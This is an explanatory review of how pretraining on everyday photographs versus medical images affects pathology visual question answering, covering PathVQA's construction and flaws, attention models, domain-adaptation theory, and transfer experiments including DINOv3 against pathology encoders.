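# Natural-image and medical pretraining in pathology visual question answering

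## How a computer answers questions about a pathology image, and where the pretraining concern began

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version, in which people can ask any question and the system replies in ordinary words. Their dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Pathology is the branch of medicine that identifies disease by examining organs, tissues and cells. In pathology VQA, the image is usually tissue under a microscope, and the question might be whether a tumour is present or which structure has died.

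Developers seldom build such a system from scratch. They adapt parts that other people have already trained on other data, very often everyday photographs and general text. These parts may represent tissue and pathologists' vocabulary poorly, and it is unclear how much a system gains when its parts are trained on medical material instead. Both doubts date back to 2020 and PathVQA, the first public set of pathology questions.

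### Tissue, stains and slides

To prepare a slide, a technician cuts a slice of tissue a few micrometres thick, lays it on glass and stains it, because unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The usual dyes are haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Naeem, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Path-RAG* that reading H&E slides is the clinical standard of care for diagnosing and staging many cancers. Other stains have narrower uses, such as immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to colour a single protein. Pathology images also include photographs of gross specimens, which are organs or pieces of organs as they appear to the naked eye.

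A microscope's magnification is the power of the objective lens times that of the eyepiece, so a 40× objective with a 10× eyepiece gives 400×. Low power shows how glands and layers are arranged, and high power shows individual nuclei. For a digital image, it is more useful to know how much tissue one pixel covers. *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent question set made using a scanner that reaches 0.147 micrometres per pixel with its 40× objective. At that resolution, a square centimetre of tissue fills about 4.6 billion pixels.

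A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire slide. The networks described below accept pictures a few hundred pixels on a side, so software cuts the image into small patches, processes each one and combines the results. A question about a patch is easier in one respect than a question about a whole slide, because somebody has already chosen the tissue that holds the answer. Some newer question sets don't give that help. *PlanPath* (2026), for example, ties each question to all of a patient's whole-slide images, and the relevant evidence may be on one slide or several. PathVQA, like most of the early medical sets, pairs each question with a single picture.

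### One question, step by step

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Medical Visual Question Answering* and found the same design in 39 of 46 medical systems. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors of numbers, called features. A text encoder does the same for the question. A fusion step combines the two sets of features, and an answering component produces the reply.

*PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a question made from a figure caption: "does microscopy show coagulative necrosis of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels?" Coagulative necrosis is tissue death in which the outlines of the cells survive for a while. The system answering the question in this example is the stacked attention network. Yang, He and colleagues (2015) designed it for photographs in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, and He, Zhang and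 colleagues later tried it on pathology.

The program first rescales the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and passes it through VGGNet, a convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters across the image in many successive layers. The network outputs a vector of 512 numbers for each region in a 14 by 14 grid. Each of the 196 regions covers 32 by 32 pixels. None of the numbers stands for "nucleus" or "vessel". The vectors are useful only to the extent that regions get different vectors when they differ in ways that matter for the answer.

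Meanwhile, each word of the question becomes a vector. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes these vectors in order, updating its internal state at each word. Its state after the last word is the question vector, *q*.

Now the fusion. A small network compares *q* with each region and gives it a score, and a function called softmax converts the 196 scores into positive weights *p* that sum to one. This weighting is what the field calls attention. With *v* for the region vectors, after a layer that brings them to the same length as *q*, the program computes:

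ṽ = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₁₉₆v₁₉₆

u = ṽ + q

The new vector *u* combines the question with the content of the regions that got the most weight. A second attention layer repeats the calculation with *u* in place of *q*. In the examples Yang and colleagues show, the first layer spreads its weight over everything the question mentions, and the second concentrates on the part that determines the answer. Adding a third layer did not improve performance further.

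Finally, a classifier assigns a probability to every answer on a fixed list, and the system returns the most probable one. For the bowel question, the candidates that matter are "yes" and "no". For open questions about photographs, Yang and colleagues used the 1,000 most common answers in the training data, which covered 82.67% of all answers. The system could not have given the other 17% or so, however good its features were.

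Yang and colleagues also sorted a sample of the network's mistakes on photographs. In 22% of them the network attended to the wrong region, and in 42% it attended to the right region but still gave the wrong answer. Recognition can therefore fail even when the network finds the right place, and one would expect features poorly suited to the subject to cause this kind of failure.

Other designs of the period mainly changed how they fused the image and question. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016) describes a method that approximates the product of every number in the image vector with every number in the question vector. Two vectors of 2,048 numbers have over four million such products, which the method compresses into a vector of 16,000 numbers. On photographs, it scored 59.8%, compared with 57.5% for joining the two vectors end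 to end. In *Bilinear Attention Networks* (2018), Kim, Jun and Zhang instead gave a weight to every pairing of a question word with an image region.

### Pretraining, freezing and fine-tuning

An image encoder has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a few thousand pathology images are too few to set them well from a random start. Researchers therefore use pretraining, which means training a model on a large general task before training or using it for the task of interest. VGGNet was pretrained to name the contents of photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. Kim and colleagues took their image regions from Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes boxes around objects, pretrained on Visual Genome, a set of about 108,000 annotated everyday images. Many of these systems also used pretrained word representations called GloVe vectors, which place words close together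 if they appear in similar contexts in a large body of text.

A developer can then freeze the pretrained encoder or fine-tune it. Freezing leaves the encoder's weights as pretraining set them, so a given picture always yields the same features and only the later parts of the system learn. Fine-tuning trains the encoder further on data for the particular task, so its weights change too. A system can also freeze some parts and fine-tune others, as Kim and colleagues did when they kept the image features fixed but fine-tuned the word vectors and the network that processes the question. Yang and colleagues froze VGGNet.

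If a frozen encoder gives nearly the same features to two tissues that a pathologist would tell apart, no later part of the model can recover the difference. Fine-tuning the encoder might recover it, but with little data it can also fit incidental details of the training images.

Most medical VQA systems of the time still started with photographs: Lin and colleagues found that 29 of 46 directly used an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They call this "a non-reasonable practice but a workable option" when data and labels are both scarce, and most medical VQA datasets then had fewer than 5,000 images.

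The design that later became dominant drops the list of answers and has a language model write the reply. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, describes an early forerunner that fed image features into the language network as though they were the first and last words of the sentence. In the present form, an image encoder again produces a vector for each region. A projector, often only a layer or two, converts each vector to the length and numerical range of the language model's word vectors. The language model takes in the converted vectors along with the words of the question, fuses the two in its own attention layers, and generates an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

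Systems of this kind are called vision-language models (VLMs), a name that also covers models that only match images with text. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical VLM, appears throughout the pathology literature. In 2026, Naeem and colleagues tested six VLMs for *PathOPEN*, two of them general-purpose and four adapted to medical or pathology data. The older concern about pretraining also applies to these models, and it now applies to more components, since the image encoder, the projector and the language model can each have a different training history.

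### Two meanings of "domain shift"

Researchers use "domain shift" for two different problems, called pretraining mismatch and deployment shift here. Pretraining mismatch is a difference between a model's pretraining data and the data for its later task, as when a model pretrained on photographs of dogs and kitchens is then used for images of stained bowel tissue. Deployment shift is a difference between a finished system's training data and the data it processes in use, as when a hospital has a different scanner, staining recipe or group of patients.

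Pretraining mismatch and deployment shift can each occur without the other. If a team fine-tunes an ImageNet encoder on slides from one hospital and tests it on more slides from that hospital, there is pretraining mismatch but hardly any deployment shift. If the encoder was instead pretrained on a million pathology slides and the finished system is used at a hospital that supplied none of them, the mismatch is small but the shift may be large.

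Fixing one problem therefore may not help with the other, and a test may measure only one of them. In PathVQA's original split, for example, He and colleagues divided the images at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test images come from the same books and library as the training images. A score on the test images doesn't show how well a model would perform at another hospital.

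### PathVQA

He and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could pass the certification examination of the American Board of Pathology. They could not use the real questions, because the board publishes only a few samples and commercial practice questions are under copyright. Pathologists had little time to write new ones, so the team used images that already came with expert text. They extracted 4,998 images, 1,670 from two textbooks, *Textbook of Pathology* and *Basic Pathology*, and 3,328 from the PEIR digital library, an online teaching collection. Software generated 32,799 question-answer pairs from the captions, and people proofread them.

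A parser broke long captions into short statements and labelled the parts of speech, and grammatical rules then turned each statement into questions. One caption stated that microscopy shows coagulative necrosis of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels. Moving the verb to the front gives the yes/no question from earlier, with the answer "yes". Deleting "coagulative necrosis" and inserting a question word gives the open-ended question "what of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels does microscopy show?"

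For questions with the answer "no", the software replaced a phrase with a random one of the same grammatical type from another caption. The set has 8,145 "yes" answers and 8,189 "no" answers, which together make up 49.8% of the total, and "what" questions make up another 40.9%. Answers average two and a half words.

The swapping introduced flaws that are visible in the raw questions on Hugging Face's *path vqa*, the dataset page for the released files. A librarian had evidently praised a good photograph of a parasite in one caption, and the resulting question, "does this image show typical excellent pinworm?", has the answer "yes". Its partner, "does acid show typical excellent pinworm?", has the answer "no" and can be answered without the picture. Other swaps produced reasonable questions, such as whether lymphangiomatosis is present. But nothing in the rule ensured that the borrowed finding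 was absent from the image, and the proofreaders worked on spelling, grammar and consistency of meaning. Among the open-ended questions, "What is present?" recurs often, apparently several times for the same picture, with answers such as "gastrointestinal", "appendix" and "pinworm". All may be true, but only one is accepted for each copy of the question.

In *Pathological Visual Question Answering*, an October 2020 follow-up, He, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that some questions might not be relevant to their images and some answers might be wrong. One of their models answered 85.7% of yes/no questions correctly with the image and 84.5% without it.

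Nor is PathVQA mainly a set of H&E slides. Lin and colleagues reproduce a question about what somebody has stripped from a brain specimen to expose its surface (the meninges), which is a question about a gross specimen. Training records on Hugging Face include the answers "x-ray barium study gastric polyp" and, simply, "face". Two groups of researchers have tried to measure the proportion by running software that counts nuclei:

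- In *Path-RAG*, Naeem and colleagues required at least five nuclei and classed 541 of 849 test images as not H&E-stained.
- In *PathOPEN*, Naeem and colleagues required more than ten and kept 1,241 of all 4,998 images, about a quarter.

Counting nuclei is a rough test for H&E tissue. It may reject a low-power H&E view, and an image that fails may still be microscopy with a different stain. Even so, both counts put H&E tissue at well under half of the collection. A model's PathVQA score therefore partly measures how well it answers questions about photographs of organs, and an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs may be less badly suited to those.

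The *PathOPEN* team also asked pathologists to rate PathVQA items that had passed the filter. They could not score 17 of 50 yes/no items (34%), because they could not understand the question or image or it did not support a judgement. They could score all 230 yes/no items from *PathOPEN*. The 34% is approximate because the sample is small, each item had one rater, and the raters differed widely on PathVQA. It is still a high proportion of unusable questions for a dataset used in so many comparisons.

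Comparing scores from different papers also requires care because the dataset has changed. The March 2020 version had 17,325 training questions and 6,012 test questions. The October version had 32,795 question-answer pairs in all, 6,761 of them for testing. The files the team shared in 2023 have 6,719 test questions and use only 4,289 images.

### The first scores

As baselines, He and colleagues ran the three methods already described, then ran the stacked attention network twice more, once with each of the other two methods' image encoders. All the pretraining used general data. ResNet-152 and VGGNet were pretrained on ImageNet, Faster R-CNN on Visual Genome, and the GloVe word vectors on sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter.

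| Method | Image encoder | Pretraining images | Yes/no accuracy (%) | Open-ended exact match (%) | Open-ended F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear attention | Faster R-CNN | Visual Genome | 68.2 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
| Compact bilinear pooling | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 57.6 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| Stacked attention | VGGNet | ImageNet | 59.4 | 1.6 | 19.7 |
| Stacked attention | Faster R-CNN | Visual Genome | 62.0 | 1.9 | 21.2 |
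| Stacked attention | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 60.1 | 1.6 | 19.8 |

Guessing gets about 50% of the yes/no questions right. Exact match counts an open-ended answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference, so "necrosis" scores zero when the reference is "coagulative necrosis". F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so its scores are much higher.

He and colleagues compare these scores with those of the same three methods on general-domain question sets, which ran from 45.5% to 66.5%. The gap between these and the 0.4 to 2.9% is large, but the comparison is unfair in several ways. The general figures mostly pool easy and hard questions. The 58.7% for stacked attention, for example, combines 79.3% on yes/no questions with 46.1% on the broad "other" category. The scoring is also more lenient. Ten people answered each question in the VQA datasets, and a system gets full credit for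 agreeing with any three of them. The 66.5% that He and colleagues list under the second VQA dataset matches the score that *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* reports for a seven-model ensemble on the first.

The gap between photographs and pathology images is smaller, but still present, when the same method is compared on similar types of question. Kim and colleagues reported that bilinear attention correctly answered 85.3% of yes/no questions and 60.3% of "other" questions about photographs. On PathVQA, it correctly answered 68.2% and 2.9%.

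### Where pretraining came in

He and colleagues gave two reasons for the low open-ended scores, neither of which was pretraining. The first was that an open-ended answer can be any string of words, so the number of possible answers is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. Their 2,200-word vocabulary allows 4.84 million two-word answers, while Yang and colleagues' classifier had a list of 1,000 answers. Test answers may also contain words that never occurred in training. The other reason was that PathVQA is small. The second VQA dataset has about 1.1 million question-answer pairs on 204,000 images, over thirty times as many pairs as PathVQA.

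He and colleagues then discussed pretraining in a short paragraph of suggestions for improving the models. They wrote that the image encoders had been pretrained on general images that "have a domain discrepancy with pathology images", which this report calls pretraining mismatch. They proposed pretraining the encoders on public medical images, preferably of pathology, collected from textbooks and websites. Similarly, they wrote that word vectors from general text "may not be able to effectively capture the semantics relevant to pathology", and proposed pretraining them on medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and research publications.

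Both ideas are plausible, but the 2020 paper tested neither. Its baseline table reports one method with three image encoders, all trained on everyday images, so the range in yes/no scores from 59.4% to 62.0% doesn't show the effect of changing the type of training image. The encoders differ in architecture and in whether they describe proposed objects or the whole picture, and He and colleagues credit the gain from Faster R-CNN to its region-specific features. Comparing the results with general-domain scores doesn't isolate the effect either, because the images, the origin of the questions, the form of the answers, the amount of training data and the scoring all differ.

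A real test of pretraining would change only the encoder's pretraining data and keep the questions, the fusion method and the encoder's architecture fixed. The March 2020 baselines include no pair of models that differ only in this way. The same team later ran its own pretraining experiments, including those in *Towards Visual Question Answering on Pathology Images* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2021).

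## Why features learned from everyday photographs may fit tissue poorly

The pretraining mismatch between photographs and slides matters less when more of what an encoder learns from photographs helps it tell tissues apart. Researchers have mostly studied this through image classification, where a model picks a label without being given a question, so most of the evidence about pathology VQA is indirect.

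### From edges to objects

In a convolutional network trained on photographs, many of the small filters in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles, and others to contrasts between two colours. The edge filters resemble Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards their borders. Later layers combine edges into corners and textures, and textures into parts such as an eye or a wheel. The last layers respond to whole objects, because the training labels name objects. Yosinski and colleagues found that early features are fairly general and later ones increasingly specific to the training task (cited in Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*).

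Edge filters should work on tissue. A filter for the boundary between a dark blue area and a pale pink one will respond to the rim of a nucleus, even if it was learned from pictures of boats. A detector for dogs' ears is probably useless. Texture filters are harder to judge. Some tissue looks like woven fabric or gravel, but the differences that matter to a pathologist may not be those that help distinguish fabrics.

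Most newer encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into one vector. Attention then combines information across the vectors in every layer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels by design, but a plain vision transformer has to learn from data that neighbours matter, which takes a great many images.

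### Orientation and colour

Unlike most photographs, a tissue section has no right way up, because the technician could have laid it on the glass at any angle. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists this as one of three main differences from photographs, along with the narrow range of colours and the dependence on field of view (how much tissue the picture covers).

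Orientation and colour matter because of how encoders learn. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers for the training task come from the data itself, not from human labels. In a common version called contrastive learning, software makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and the encoder learns to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. It therefore learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Recipes designed for photographs recolour images strongly but don't turn them upside down. Nearly the opposite would suit H&E slides, because turning the tissue changes nothing of medical interest, while the stain colours separate nuclei from their surroundings.

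Kang and colleagues varied these settings while pretraining encoders on slides, then fine-tuned each encoder to outline and classify nuclei. They scored the results by panoptic quality, which measures both how well nuclei are found and how accurately they are traced, with a maximum of 100. Adding upside-down flips raised the score from 50.71 to 51.03. Their best recipe, which used weak recolouring, scored 51.61, and the same recipe with strong recolouring scored 50.51. These differences are small, so orientation and colour look like minor parts of the problem. However, the dataset had only 41 images, and the experiment doesn't measure how much worse an encoder trained on photographs would do, because every encoder in the comparison learned from tissue.

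### Size, repetition and nuclear detail

A good encoder for photographs recognises a dog whether it fills the frame or stands far off in a field. On a slide, the magnification fixes how much tissue each pixel covers, so a structure's size in the image is evidence for diagnosis. Enlarged nuclei, for example, are one sign of cancer, and an encoder that has learned to ignore size would ignore that sign too.

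The best magnification also depends on the question. *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology* (2023) notes that pathology concepts require a large range of resolutions and fields of view. Grading prostate cancer takes a wide view of how the glands are arranged, while naming a single cell takes a close one. Pretraining at the same magnification as the later task is not always best, though. When Kang and colleagues tested encoders on lymph node patches taken at about 40×, one pretrained only on 20× images scored 85.2%, and one pretrained only on 40× images scored 80.8%. They suspect that the wider views helped because they are more varied.

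Tissue images also differ from everyday photographs in how many objects they contain. An ImageNet photograph often has one clear subject, as Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transfusion*, whereas doctors read many medical images by looking for small local variations. A patch of H&E tissue may hold hundreds of nuclei with no main subject, and the diagnosis may depend on how crowded they are or on a single unusual one. *Self supervised contrastive learning for digital histopathology* (2020) reports that contrastive learning worked badly on images that differed only in small details, such as single tumour cells in a small part of a patch. The resulting features were noisy, a problem that rarely arises with natural scenes.

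Much newer systems still have difficulty counting and comparing small structures. In an example from *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the pathology model Patho-R1 were asked which of two regions had more densely packed nuclei, and both chose the wrong one. In another, both miscounted but still gave the correct final answer. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but Patho-R1's mistakes suggest that pathology training doesn't automatically fix the problem.

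Many diagnoses depend on fine detail in or around the nucleus. Nuclear atypia means that nuclei have an abnormal size, shape or texture. Pathologists also distinguish normal from atypical mitotic figures, the visible chromosomes of dividing cells, by how material only a few micrometres across is arranged. An encoder can fail here because it never learned to use such detail or because its input image doesn't contain it.

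### A nucleus in pixels

Scanners commonly produce images at about 0.5 micrometres per pixel, which pathologists call 20×. At that scale, a nucleus 7 micrometres wide spans:

7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 pixels

At 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a nucleus is about the size of one input patch of a vision transformer. The transformer starts with roughly one vector for a nucleus that lines up with the patch grid, but a nucleus that doesn't line up is split across several patches. *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports a median of one patch per cell in real tissue at this resolution. Some encoders use a coarser grid. *DaX* (2026), a pathology encoder paper, lists 32-pixel patches for PLIP, a model that matches pathology images with text. At the same resolution, each of these patches would be 16 micrometres wide, enough to fit two such nuclei side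 by side.

Now suppose that somebody wants to ask about a larger field, 1,344 pixels on a side, and the encoder accepts only 224. The field is 672 micrometres wide. Shrinking it to 224 pixels divides each dimension by six, so each pixel now covers 3 micrometres:

7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 pixels

The nucleus has shrunk from about 154 pixels in area to about 4, so its shape is barely visible and any texture inside it is lost. A 14-pixel patch, which used to hold one nucleus, now covers a square 42 micrometres wide.

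Medical pretraining alone can't restore detail lost in shrinking the image. Two fields that differ only in the lost detail become the same 224-pixel image, and any encoder will give them the same features. At best, an encoder trained on tissue could guess the missing detail from coarser signs that tend to accompany it. To recover the detail itself, a developer has to supply more pixels, either with a larger input or by cutting the field into tiles. Thirty-six tiles of 224 pixels would cover the example at full resolution, but the model would then have 36 times as many patch vectors to process. Current pathology encoders differ widely in input size. *DaX* lists widths from 224 pixels for several models up to 768 for its own.

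Several experiments show that resolution matters in practice, though none of them isolates it in question answering:

- In the gene-expression work, pathology encoders predicted the activity of genes in individual cells. Compared with 40× input, accuracy (measured as correlation) fell by 5.6% at 20× and by 19.8% at 10×, even though the lower magnifications showed more surrounding tissue. Cropping to a single cell cost 15.5%, so context mattered too.
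- Kang and colleagues kept the pretraining slides the same and halved a vision transformer's patch width from 16 to 8 pixels. With the encoder frozen, the nucleus score rose from 32.5 to 42.7. A 16-pixel transformer pretrained on labelled photographs had scored 21.4, so the finer grid added nearly as much as the change from photographs to slides.
- *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) presents a VLM that takes in whole slides at high resolution and outperformed MedGemma, a general medical VLM working from a reduced thumbnail. The paper credits both the slide input and a pathology encoder, and the comparison can't separate them.

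Chen, Meng and Su (2026) warn in *PathGLS* that the same loss of detail affects automatic scoring. Standard measures of how well a text matches an image usually shrink the image first, which removes features such as nuclear atypia. A program could then mark a description of abnormal nuclei as right or wrong without the detail needed to check it.

### What the standard error bound covers

Learning theory has a well-known result about training on one kind of data and testing on another, and it is tempting to apply it here. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives their correct labels. Let S be the source domain, where a classifier trains, and T the target domain, where it is tested. Every classifier *h* in a chosen set H answers 0 or 1. Its error rates in the two domains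 are εₛ(h) and εₜ(h). Then, for every *h* in the set:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

For each pair of classifiers *h* and *h′* in H, the distance *d* compares the probability that they give different answers on a source input with the probability that they do so on a target input. It is twice the largest gap between these probabilities over all pairs. It can be estimated from unlabelled images, though this adds an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, εₛ + εₜ, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

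The proof uses *h\**, the classifier with the smallest combined error. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h\** plus the rate at which *h* and *h\** disagree on target inputs. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ *d*, by the definition of *d*. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

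A large distance *d* between photographs and slides doesn't imply that an encoder pretrained on photographs must do badly. One reason is that the bound applies to a single classifier that answers the same question in both domains. ImageNet labels name things like dog breeds, while a pathology label might be "necrosis present". No classifier in the argument therefore has both a meaningful source error and a meaningful target error, and λ has no clear meaning either. The encoder's weights carry over from ImageNet, but the developer then trains a new answering component on pathology data and often changes the encoder as well.

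Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of the two domains, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The gap between this mixed error and the true target error is at most:

(1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ)

When α = 1, only target examples count, and the distance between domains drops out of the calculation. Fine-tuning on pathology labels alone resembles this case, although the theory doesn't account for the useful starting point that pretraining provides.

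An upper bound also can't show that an error is large. A simple program could probably tell slides from holiday photographs almost every time. If H contains such a classifier and one that always answers 0, *d* is close to its maximum of 2, and the bound allows any target error up to 100%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually impractical to compute and often makes the bound very loose. Its own bound replaces λ with a term for how far the two labelling rules differ, which again assumes that the labels can be compared. The theory fits deployment shift better, where the hospital changes but the question stays the same. Evidence about pretraining mismatch has to come from experiments.

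### Transfusion and the reuse of features

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues tested whether ImageNet pretraining helped medical imaging. They trained networks from random weights or fine-tuned them from ImageNet weights, using about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. Neither set contains pathology slides. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

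On the retinal images, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 96.4% when trained from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. Much smaller networks came close to these scores and gained practically nothing from pretraining. The chest X-ray results were mixed. Pretraining mattered more with only 5,000 retinal images for training. It then raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller network's only from 93.6% to 93.9%. This suggests that pretraining was partly making up for ResNet-50 being too big.

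They then found that features from ImageNet remained mainly in the lowest two layers or groups of layers. Filling the first layer with artificial Gabor filters worked as well as copying its ImageNet weights. Training was faster even when they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each layer. So part of the benefit credited to knowledge from photographs came from starting the weights in a sensible range.

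Matsoukas and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more kinds of network and five medical datasets. One was PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 H&E patches from lymph nodes, each labelled as cancerous or normal. By their measure of distance, an imperfect one, it was the furthest of the five from ImageNet. They started each network in three ways and then fine-tuned it. The AUCs on PatchCamelyon were:

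| Network | Random weights | Random, with ImageNet mean and variance | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Swin-T (transformer with some convolution-like design) | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| DeiT-S (plain vision transformer) | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

The table's results for convolutional networks fit *Transfusion*, since the learned features add almost nothing once the weights are in the right range. DeiT-S, a transformer, improved by about four points with the real ImageNet weights but not at all with only their statistics, so it must have reused something learned from photographs, which doesn't fit *Transfusion*. A network pretrained on photographs also has the best tissue score in the table. Matsoukas and colleagues found that transformers reuse features mostly in their early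 layers, and that transferring the first five of DeiT's twelve blocks worked about as well as transferring all twelve. That fits the idea that the general early features carry over and the object detectors aren't needed.

*Transfusion* and this follow-up compared pretraining on photographs with no pretraining, not with pretraining on pathology images. Pretraining on photographs does well in that comparison when labelled tissue images are scarce. On BACH, a set of 400 breast-tissue images in four classes, Kang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 reached 61.7% accuracy when fine-tuned from random weights and 86.7% from ImageNet weights. Their three versions pretrained on slides scored 82.5%, 85.0% and 90.8%. With so few images, a difference of a few points amounts to a handful of test cases, but the 25-point gain from photographs is harder to attribute to chance. PathVQA, with 4,998 images,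 is much closer in size to BACH than to PatchCamelyon.

Kang and colleagues also ran a test close to the controlled comparison that PathVQA's baselines lack. They pretrained a ResNet-50 with the same contrastive method, once on ImageNet and once on slides, and froze both encoders. The slide encoder scored 5.8 points higher on BACH, 4.4 higher on lymph node patches and 0.7 higher on colorectal tissue, but 2.7 lower on colorectal polyps. Its pretraining used 19 million patches, compared with roughly a million photographs for the ImageNet encoder, and image alterations tailored to tissue, so the result favours slides without showing how much of the advantage comes from their content. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes pathology pretraining as now standard practice.

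### DINOv3 on medical images

ImageNet encoders are old, and pretraining on a much larger collection of photographs might be enough to produce features that suit tissue. Meta's DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained by self-supervised learning on about 1.7 billion everyday images, is a good test of this. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three of the smaller versions on a wide range of medical tasks. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small component on top, so the scores mostly reflect the features DINOv3 had already learned.

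DINOv3 did well in radiology. On CT-RATE, a set of 47,000 chest CT volumes labeled for 18 abnormalities, DINOv3-B (the middle of three sizes) reached an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.731 for CT-CLIP, which had learned from CT scans and their reports, and 0.629 for the older CT-Net. CT-CLIP had less training data, however, with only about 50,000 examples. On chest X-rays, DINOv3 was roughly level with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and text from biomedical articles, and sometimes better.

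Tissue was another matter. Liu and colleagues used three pathology datasets, all whole-slide images:

- Camelyon16 has 399 H&E slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect spread of breast cancer. They trained on 270 slides and tested on the other 129.
- Camelyon17 provided 324 test slides from centres that had supplied nothing to Camelyon16. This is external validation, meaning a test on data from institutions that supplied no training data.
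- BCNB has biopsy slides from 1,058 patients with early breast cancer. The tasks are to predict whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes and the status of four molecular markers: ER, PR, HER2 and Ki67.

Software cut each slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, and the frozen encoder turned each patch into features. A small trained network then weighted the patches, combined their features into one vector and used it to classify the slide. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with three other encoders for comparison: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and UNI and CONCH, both trained on pathology images.

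| Frozen encoder | Pretraining data | Camelyon16 AUC | Camelyon16 accuracy (%) | Camelyon17 AUC | Camelyon17 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 0.842 | 71.3 | 0.852 | 72.3 |
| DINOv3-S | Photographs | 0.840 | 84.7 | 0.854 | 76.1 |
| DINOv3-B | Photographs | 0.805 | 80.0 | 0.792 | 71.0 |
| UNI | Pathology slides | 0.965 | 95.1 | 0.932 | 93.7 |
| CONCH | Pathology images and captions | 0.961 | 94.4 | 0.932 | 93.9 |

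Despite training on over a billion more photographs, DINOv3 had no higher AUC than a ResNet-50 from the previous decade, though DINOv3-S was more accurate on Camelyon16. The gap between DINOv3 and the pathology encoders is large in practice. On Camelyon16, DINOv3-S missed about 32% of the slides with tumour, while UNI missed about 6%. DINOv3 also trailed the pathology encoders on BCNB. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since *DaX* lists CONCH at 90 million weights and DINOv3-B at 86 million, both with 16-pixel patches. Shrinking the images doesn't explain it either, because all the encoders worked from patches of the same slides. But CONCH and DINOv3-B also differ in training method, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of training on photographs instead of tissue.

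Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3, which was pretrained on Instagram photographs, learned object-centred features that capture shapes and structures well. Many findings on X-rays and CT scans appear as shapes and structures, but pathology slides call for fine texture and patterns of cells. The hypothesis is reasonable, and DINOv3's poor results in tracing neurons on electron microscope images are consistent with it. However, those tests compared a frozen DINOv3 with networks built and fully trained for the task, and Liu and colleagues did not vary how object-centred the pretraining photographs were.

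The frozen encoder is the most important limit on the result, and Liu and colleagues say they did not explore fine-tuning. Balezo, Bourgade and colleagues (2025) did, in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images*. They entered a larger version, DINOv3-H+, in the MIDOG 2025 competition to separate atypical from normal mitotic figures, a task that depends almost entirely on nuclear detail. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, with about 1.3 million parameters in all. The training set had 16,398 labelled figures, each in a crop 128 pixels wide.

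Their model won with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 90.8% on tumours from 12 types of human and animal cancer. In a separate experiment, they froze the smaller DINOv3-L and trained only a linear classifier on its features. This scored 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Further self-supervised training on about 260,000 crops resembling mitoses raised the score to 63.1%. The 53.4% and 90.8% come from different model sizes and different evaluations, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the effect of fine-tuning. Still, the winning score is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining on photographs makes an encoder unfit for tissue.

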